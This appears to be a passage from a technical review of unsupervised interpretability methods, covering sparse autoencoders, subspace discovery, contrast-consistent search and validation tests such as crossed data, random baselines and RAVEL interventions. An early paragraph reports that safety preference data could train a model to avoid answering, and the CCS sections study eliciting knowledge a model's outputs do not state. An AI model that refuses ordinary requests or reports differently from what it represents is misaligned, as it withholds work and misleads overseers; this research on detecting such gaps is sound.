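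Some features that were stronger in rejected replies were unsurprising, such as "crime and malicious activities" and "violent or aggressive behavior descriptions". Others, such as "transition words and phrases" and "legal and formal language", seemed irrelevant to safety. The team traced these to reply length. Rejected replies averaged 49 tokens and chosen replies 38, because annotators consistently preferred unhelpful replies to harmful ones, and the unhelpful replies were often a single irrelevant sentence. A model trained on these preferences might learn to avoid answering.

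The Matryoshka autoencoder instead highlighted features for things like bicycle components. But some of the T-SAE's top features were uninformative too. The one with the largest difference was "varied text concepts", and "the word the" was among the top 15. Counting tokens would also have revealed the difference in length, although the features gave a reason to look for it.

To test steering, the team strengthened each of the 30 features in Gemma-2-2B and had Llama-3.3-70B grade the resulting text. T-SAE features gave a better trade-off between expressing the concept and staying coherent. At a high strength, a T-SAE feature for medical case reports still produced a readable case report, while the corresponding Matryoshka feature produced a long string of repeated digits. The grades do not measure whether other concepts stayed the same, so they are evidence of more effective steering but not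 of independent control.

### A comparison on a larger model

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) retrained a T-SAE on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates. They compared it with BatchTopK and with three autoencoders that encode the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. All five had 65,536 features and trained on the same billion tokens.

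Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average of the chunk it receives. Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, and Joint-Chunk does both. The language model processes the two chunks separately, so attention cannot leak words from one chunk into the other's activation.

Like CPC, Cross-Chunk predicts one part of a text from another, but it needs no negatives because its target, an activation of the frozen language model, cannot collapse. An encoder that gave every chunk the same code could predict only the average activation, which would leave a large error.

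| Test | BatchTopK | T-SAE | Best reported chunk-level result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that express a high-level concept | 17.2% | 16.8% | 34.8% (Mean-Chunk) |
| Finding another chunk of the same document | below 64.1% | 64.1% | 77.0% (Cross-Chunk) |
| Nearest neighbours from the same scientific field | 66.7% | 67.8% | 70.6% (Cross-Chunk) |
| Recognising reasoning without its usual words | 46.6% | 25.9% | 64.0% (Joint-Chunk) |

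For the first row, a language model judged whether features expressed high-level concepts, using a random sample of 1,000 from each dictionary. The T-SAE's contrastive term applies to only a fifth of its features, the high-level block, which limits how far it could raise the share that passed. But if every feature in that block had passed, the share would have been at least about 20%. The actual share was lower, so some features in the block must have failed.

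The second row shows how often the correct chunk was among the top five of 749 candidates. The two chunks shared few words, so matching vocabulary helped little. The T-SAE did better than BatchTopK here, which agrees with the original finding that T-SAE features track the text as a whole.

The last row averages two rates. One is how often a feature detects a kind of reasoning, such as backtracking, after a rewrite removes the usual words, such as "wait". The other is how often it stays inactive when those words appear without the reasoning. A feature that is never active would score 50%, and both token-level methods scored lower. This suggests that the selected features respond mainly to words. But the test was especially difficult for these two methods, because the rewritten texts deliberately included the words that had activated their features. On the original passages, the T-SAE detected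 reasoning more often than any other method.

When Wang and colleagues retrained the T-SAE, they also used a temperature of 0.1, which makes the contrastive term much stronger than in the original, and gave the high-level reconstruction less weight. The retrained model's weaknesses are therefore not simply due to the mild contrastive term in the original formula. However, the comparison provides little evidence about separation, because it evaluates individual features and whole codes and does not test what each block contains.

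### Following features through reinforcement learning

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a T-SAE to study reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The T-SAE has 24,576 features and was trained on layer 16 of a Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B model that had already been through reinforcement learning on the full set of problems. The researchers then kept the T-SAE fixed and tracked how features changed in copies of the model trained on easy, medium or hard problems. A problem counted as hard if the original model failed it in all eight attempts.

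The main measure compares a feature's strength on words associated with reasoning with its strength on other words. By this measure, 35 features became more important only with hard problems, 5 only with easy ones and 4 only with medium ones. Some of the 35 promote words such as "implies" and "assume", but the paper describes most of the others as probable statistical artefacts. Since the measure depends on a list of words, an increase could reflect more frequent use of those words rather than better reasoning.

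The team then used the features to guide training. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose to 38.4%, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training. More than three quarters of this gain came from AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, where two more correct answers raised accuracy from 10.0% to 16.7%. The comparison did not include guidance from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, so it does not show that the contrastive term helped.

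In another comparison, the contrastive term seemed to make little difference to reasoning features. The team sorted features by the token on which they were most active. Of the 24,576 features in each dictionary, 2,837 peaked on reasoning keywords in an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 2,875 in the T-SAE. The number that peaked on punctuation and spaces fell from 1,987 to 1,178, and the number that peaked on structural tokens rose from 217 to 989.

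### Predictable is not the same as constant

A T-SAE is designed to find features that stay the same, but context can also predict features that change. For example, a noun is likely after "the", which is not a noun. *Priors in Time* therefore introduces Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part that the context predicts and a residual that contains new information. The paper argues that ordinary sparse autoencoders implicitly treat concepts as independent over time, which conflicts with how activations behave.

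This split is closer to CPC than the T-SAE's split is, since CPC also rewards an encoder for keeping whatever helps to predict the future, whether or not it stays constant. But the predictable part can contain topic, grammar and style together, so separating it from the residual does not separate these factors from each other.

### Finding subspaces without pairs

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) looks for blocks of coordinates directly. Its method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), rotates the activations and divides the new coordinates into blocks. Within each block, it finds each activation's nearest neighbour and trains the rotation to minimise the distances between them. Because a rotation preserves lengths, the method cannot reduce these distances by shrinking all the activations to a point.

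The toy world with hue and position shows why short distances can indicate the right axes. Suppose the two factors are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and each block has one coordinate. For N random points on a line, the average distance to the nearest neighbour is about L/(2N), where L is the length of the range they cover. This length is 1 for each true factor and √2 for each coordinate of a code rotated by 45 degrees. The distances are therefore about 41% larger in the rotated code, so the NDM loss is lower for the true axes.

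This is a form of linear ICA and, like other forms of linear ICA, it fails for Gaussian factors of equal variance. Huang and Hahn explain the general case using total correlation, the sum of the blocks' entropies minus the entropy of the whole vector. A rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole vector, so concentrating the points within each block reduces the dependence between blocks.

NDM also suits superposition. A word can have only one predecessor, so the features for different previous words never occur together. These features can share a small subspace with overlapping directions, while independent information such as the topic occupies another subspace. NDM determines the size of the subspaces by starting with small ones and merging any two that still share too much information.

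Huang and Hahn tested NDM on GPT-2 Small, using tasks for which earlier work had identified what information the model uses and where. They replaced the activation in one block with its value from another text that differed in a single respect, such as the previous word or a person's name. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effects on the output were across blocks. It is 0 if every block has the same effect and close to 1 if a single block accounts for nearly all of the effect. The average was 0.71 for NDM, 0.56 for blocks built from groups of sparse autoencoder features, at most 0.38 for principal components, and 0.21 for a random rotation.

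The result was weaker for a person's name, where NDM scored 0.50 and the groups of sparse autoencoder features scored 0.74. These scores are not adjusted for the size or variance of the blocks. The team chose NDM's settings based on results from these same tests, so the average is probably somewhat optimistic. A high Gini coefficient shows that one kind of information is concentrated in one block, but that block may also contain other information.

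Huang and Hahn address this last problem more directly in a test on larger models. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B texts that stated a falsehood, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then asked it to complete the same statement. The model repeated the falsehood about 60% of the time and otherwise answered from what it had learned in training.

They then took activations from a text in which a made-up name replaced Planck's throughout, so the model had no stored knowledge to use. Inserting only one block of 256 coordinates from this text made the model repeat the falsehood every time. When the same block came from a text that disrupted copying instead, it had no effect on how often the model used its stored knowledge. Another block, of 64 coordinates, affected copying but not the use of stored knowledge. Results for Gemma-2-2B were similar.

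Among these methods, this is the best evidence that an unsupervised loss can find parts of an activation that control different things. However, the blocks are coarse, with at least 32 coordinates each, and Huang and Hahn could not interpret some of the small ones. They also assume that the subspaces are perpendicular, but the model's concepts need not lie in perpendicular subspaces.

### Pairs that differ in several unknown concepts

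Finding a direction for each concept requires pairs that provide more information. The sparse shift autoencoder of Joshi and colleagues uses pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts but share others. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three concepts and share two.

If activations are linear in the concepts, x = Ac, the difference between two activations is

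x′ − x = A(c′ − c).

Concepts that the two texts share drop out of this equation. The method can therefore work even if a model represents far more concepts than it has coordinates, as long as the concepts that vary somewhere in the data have linearly independent directions. The autoencoder reconstructs the difference from a code and limits the code's average number of non-zero entries.

Joshi and colleagues prove that this recovers each varying concept up to order and scale. The proof requires that, for every concept, each of the others changes in some pair where that concept stays fixed. For example, if there are three concepts and every pair changes two of them, the condition holds when all three combinations occur. It fails if the first two concepts always change together, since no pair then distinguishes them. The theorem also requires the limit on non-zero entries to equal the true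 average number of changed concepts, which a researcher would not usually know.

It also assumes that the sizes of the changes vary continuously, which excludes concepts with only two values. Suppose tense and voice can each change by 1 or −1. Only tense changes in 20% of the pairs, only voice in another 20%, and both in the remaining 60%. The true code then has an average of 0.2 + 0.2 + 2 · 0.6 = 1.6 non-zero entries. A mixed code could instead represent the two changes a and b as (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2. Both of its entries are non-zero when one concept changes, but only one is when both change. Its average is 2 · 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.4, so choosing the sparsest code would give the wrong answer. Continuous changes avoid this problem because two of them would almost never cancel exactly.

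Joshi and colleagues report that the method recovered concepts from several language datasets and models. In many settings, it was also better than ordinary sparse autoencoders and supervised steering methods at predicting the activation that would result from changing a concept. These results are direct evidence about separating individual concepts, which the T-SAE experiments do not test. But the theory and method concern the last token's activation after the final layer, so accurate predictions there do not show how a change at an earlier layer would affect the rest of the computation.

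### Changing the language model itself

All these methods analyse a model without altering it. LLM-JEPA, which Hai Huang, LeCun and Balestriero proposed in 2025, instead adds a term to the next-token prediction loss used in training. The term trains the model to predict the vector for one version of some content from the vector for another, such as the vector for a database query from the vector for the same request in English. Li and colleagues, who found that activations are further apart for text that a model predicts well, also tried a training term that pushes activations apart.

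LLM-JEPA reports better performance on tasks such as writing queries, and Li and colleagues report better text prediction. These gains are not evidence that the factors are separated. The added loss terms depend only on distances or angles between vectors, so they cannot favour a code with one factor per coordinate. Changing the training also changes the activations, so we can learn little from the results about how concepts are arranged in the original model.

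Adding VICReg's variance and covariance penalties to a language model's training would have the same limitation. None of the methods above applies those penalties to frozen activations either. Support for using VICReg on frozen activations still comes from the linear theory and from results on images, while InfoNCE has at least some support from the partial separation in the T-SAE experiments.

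## How can one check that the intended factor was found?

A loss on pairs can reach its minimum without finding the intended factor. The best-studied example is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for truth in a language model's activations. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced CCS as a way to recover a model's latent knowledge even when its output is false.

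### Looking for truth in contrasting pairs

CCS turns each yes–no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", without using the correct answers. One text is true and the other is false. CCS takes the activation of the last token of each text. It then subtracts the mean "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and the mean "No" activation from each "No" activation, to remove the difference between the two words.

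A linear probe with a sigmoid then maps each activation to a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. If these numbers are p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", the loss for one question is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term measures consistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. It works like an invariance term, because p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ are two estimates of the same quantity. A probe that always outputs 0.5 makes this term zero. The second term, confidence, prevents this collapse by adding 0.25 to that probe's loss, much as VICReg's variance term penalises constant coordinates.

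VICReg requires variation across a batch, while CCS requires it only within each pair. A probe that outputs 1 for every "Yes" text and 0 for every "No" text has zero CCS loss even though it gives the same answer to every question. Subtracting each group's mean activation from that group rules this out for a linear probe, because the average score before the sigmoid is then the same for both groups.

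Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets. Averaged over five models, including T5 and GPT-J, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The CCS loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so the team used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

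### Other features that fit the loss equally well

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes–no property of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. Let h be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if not, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0.

The property could be whether the question contains an even number of letters. The theorem does not show that a linear probe can express every such property or that training would find it, so the team also ran experiments with 50 random seeds per method.

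In one experiment, they asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, about the sentiment of film reviews and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS and two simpler methods, PCA and k-means clustering, predicted sentiment no better than chance. PCA and k-means separated the prompts by the random word instead. Many of the CCS runs did too, some with 100% accuracy. Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a CCS direction that identifies the word must respond to the combination of the word and the "positive" or "negative" label.

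A more realistic distractor was a sentence giving the opinion, again chosen at random, of a character called Alice. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test, the examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever a text was about a company. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS runs predicted Alice's wrong answer, while PCA and k-means mostly remained accurate. Probes trained with labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the right answer.

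In these experiments, CCS found a direction other than the intended one, but this does not show that the model represents Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that the direction might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one in the label.

### Replies and later work

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that only a few features behave like truth, because a model that predicts internet text can use features that represent the beliefs of many different groups and people. If there were only a few, a researcher could list them all and pick the right one.

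Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, explain why CCS tends to find the most prominent feature. On five datasets where CCS works well, Llama-2-7B probes trained with only the confidence term reached 81–100% accuracy, while those trained with only the consistency term reached 60–70%. Preventing collapse in other ways did not make up for the missing confidence term, which also pulls the probe towards directions of high variance.

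One can replace the loss with an eigenvalue problem much like the one for linear VICReg. There, a factor with correlation ρ between the two views has eigenvalue 2(1 − ρ). A factor that always takes opposite values in the two views has ρ = −1 and the highest possible eigenvalue, 4. If only one eigenvalue stands out, the pairs probably contrast only one thing.

On COPA, a set of questions about plausible causes and effects, two eigenvalues stood out. The top direction predicted the correct answer with only 53% accuracy. Schouten and Bloem read the texts with the most extreme values and found that this direction tracked sentiment, because the two options often differed in how pleasant they were. The second direction predicted the answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs. The eigenvalues showed that the pairs differed in more than one way, but identifying the differences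 required examples and labels.

A few labels may therefore help more than a better loss. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) averages the displacement from wrong to correct answers over 50 labelled examples per task, and reports much larger gains in accuracy than a label-free search based on consistency. The paper argues that an average cannot overfit the way a trained probe can. But the average can still include a confound, such as length if the correct answers in the sample are also longer.

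Training with a loss on pairs finds something that the two members of each pair share, as with InfoNCE and VICReg, or something in which they differ, as with CCS. Most pairs share or differ in several factors at once, and the loss can be equally low whichever of these the output encodes. A check must therefore use information that the loss did not use.

### Probing for the unwanted factor

If a method is supposed to put topic in one block and syntax in another, testing it requires four probes, one for each factor in each block. A high score for topic in the topic block shows that the block encodes topic, but only a score near chance for syntax in the same block suggests separation. SepCLR passed this kind of test for digits drawn on photographs, while temporal sparse autoencoders failed it for part of speech.

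If a linear probe scores at chance, the block may still encode the factor nonlinearly, so a nonlinear probe is worth trying too. A probe can also score above chance on a factor the block was not meant to capture. For example, if topic and sentiment are correlated in the data, a probe can predict sentiment from a block that encodes only topic.

### Data that cross the factors

Crossed data remove the correlation by including every combination of the factors equally often. Suppose a researcher wants a topic direction for texts that are either recipes or war reports. Let t be 1 for recipes and −1 for war reports, and let s be 1 for positive and −1 for negative sentiment. The method finds the output

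y = 0.4t + 0.6s.

If topic and sentiment both stay the same within every training pair, a mixture of the two has zero invariance loss, just as topic alone would. The two factors are also correlated in ordinary text, where most recipes are positive and most war reports are negative.

| Text | Share of ordinary data | Share of crossed data | y | Topic predicted from the sign of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
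| Positive recipe | 45% | 25% | 1.0 | recipe |
| Negative recipe | 5% | 25% | −0.2 | war report |
| Positive war report | 5% | 25% | 0.2 | recipe |
| Negative war report | 45% | 25% | −1.0 | war report |

The sign of y predicts sentiment perfectly on both ordinary and crossed data. Its accuracy for topic is 90% on ordinary data, which could be mistaken for success, but falls to chance (50%) on crossed data. The researcher should keep the classifier fixed between the two tests, because refitting the threshold on the crossed data, for instance to 0.5, would raise the accuracy for topic to 75% and hide part of the failure.

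*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of test to CCS, PCA and several prompting methods, using Llama 3.1 8B. One dataset contains political statements whose truth is uncorrelated with their political leaning. When the prompt asked for political leaning, every method's answers matched leaning better than truth. When the prompt asked for truth, the answers still matched leaning better for every method except ensembles of PCA probes.

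The size of the problem depends on the distractor. The team took mathematics problems with one correct and one incorrect solution, and altered one of the two at random. Adding a statement that a character agreed with that solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the tense by less than 2. Combining many probes, or adding labels from an easier task, helped only in some cases.

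Crossing can also reveal unexpected factors. Schouten and Bloem wrote four statements about each city, naming the right or wrong country, each with and without a negation. They found three perpendicular directions, one for whether the statement was true, one for whether it would be true without the negation, and one for whether it contained a negation. The result may depend on the model, since *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that the truth direction for affirmative statements and the general truth direction are more consistent in more capable models.

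The crossed test can check whether a feature responds to particular words or to their meaning by separating the two. Wang and colleagues removed the words that usually signal backtracking from passages that contain it. Mean-Chunk features still detected 66% of these passages, compared with under 5% for each of the two token-level autoencoders.

Writing such data takes effort, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that even CCS needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases. Crossed data may be necessary for training as well as testing, because no unsupervised reconstruction loss can reliably separate two features that always occur together without further assumptions (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

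### Untrained models, random directions and shuffled pairs

A score means little without a baseline from a case where there is nothing to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, reconstruction and automated interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models. A random network's activations still contain information about the input tokens, which may be enough to produce features that are easy to describe.

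In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model but held part of the autoencoder at or near random values.

| Measure | Autoencoder with random parts | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one attribute | 0.73 | 0.72 |

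At least one of these baselines is only partly random, because it lets each feature's direction move until its cosine with the random starting direction falls to 0.8. Such a direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature that is perpendicular to the starting direction. The comparison therefore shows only that these scores are not enough to establish that trained features are meaningful, not that the features are meaningless.

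Artificial data gave more direct evidence. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

The natural baseline for a loss on pairs is to shuffle the partners. Unrelated partners share no factors, so with unlimited data every eigenvalue of linear VICReg would be 2. With limited data, shuffled pairs show how far the eigenvalues spread by chance. If there are fewer pairs than coordinates, some directions look perfectly stable even after shuffling.

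Wang and colleagues measure whether a feature persists through a document by taking the probability that it is active in both of two adjacent chunks and subtracting the same probability for chunks from different documents. A feature that is active in 60% of all chunks would be active in both chunks of about 36% of pairs from different documents. If it is active in both chunks of 38% of adjacent pairs, almost all of its apparent persistence is due to how common it is.

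### Agreement between training runs

If the theory guarantees that every optimal solution recovers the same factors, training with different random seeds should give the same result, up to the stated ambiguity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained nine autoencoders on the same activations from Pythia-160M, in the same order, changing only the seed. Each had about 32,000 features. For each pair of autoencoders, they matched features one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

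By this standard, two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. About 35% of the features in one autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a clear description of a feature is not evidence that another run would find it. Autoencoders with a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths shared more features than those with a fixed number of active features.

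Rotating VICReg's outputs leaves the loss unchanged, so comparing two runs coordinate by coordinate would be too strict. A better test is whether a rotation maps one run's outputs to the other's. The linear method has an exact solution and no random seed, but one can repeat it on different samples of pairs.

If runs disagree, the method has not identified a unique set of factors in practice. In Schouten and Bloem's tests on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the accuracy of CCS ranged from 49% to 90% across 30 seeds. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because every run can find the same wrong factor. When the prompt included Alice's explicit opinion, CCS was more consistent across seeds than with the random words, but it consistently predicted Alice's opinion.

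### Changing one attribute and measuring the others

Interventions test whether the model uses the information that a probe finds in a block. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for such interventions, covering five kinds of entity, including cities and Nobel laureates. To test a proposed "continent" feature, one runs Llama2-7B on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the feature's value with its value from a text about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". With the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be "French".

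The Cause score is the share of cases in which the intended attribute changes correctly, and the Iso score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The overall score is their average. The table gives this score for entities and for prompts that were not in the methods' training data.

| Method | Supervision | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation | none | 40.5% | 39.5% |
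| Principal components | none | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | none | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial linear probe | attribute labels | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | desired output after a swap | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | the same, plus keeping other attributes fixed | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The researchers used labels to choose which components or features to swap for the two unsupervised methods with learned features. DAS learns a subspace by training directly on the results of such swaps.

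An intervention with no effect would have a Cause score near 0 and an Iso score near 100%, so it would score about 50% overall. Principal components and the sparse autoencoder scored lower than that. Part of the autoencoder's shortfall may come from reconstruction error, which disturbs the activation even if the feature is right. Reporting Cause and Iso separately is important because an overall score of 50% can mean that a method changes everything or nothing.

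All five supervised methods tested had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude, but language and continent were separable. For the country feature found by multi-task DAS, the Iso score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. A low score can therefore be due to how the model represents the attributes at that layer, as well as to a poor method.

Interventions also need baselines, because in the last row of Korznikov and colleagues' comparison, which used RAVEL, the autoencoder with random parts did as well as the trained one. Swapping also creates combinations the model may never have produced, such as Tokyo's continent with the rest of Paris's activation, although each part comes from a real text.

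*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a newer benchmark, found results similar to RAVEL's on tasks that included arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions. DAS again performed best, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than the model's original coordinates. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a competition based on MIB, reports substantial improvements from nonlinear maps. But a more flexible map can also fit the training swaps more easily without matching how the model works, so tests on new inputs and untrained models matter more.
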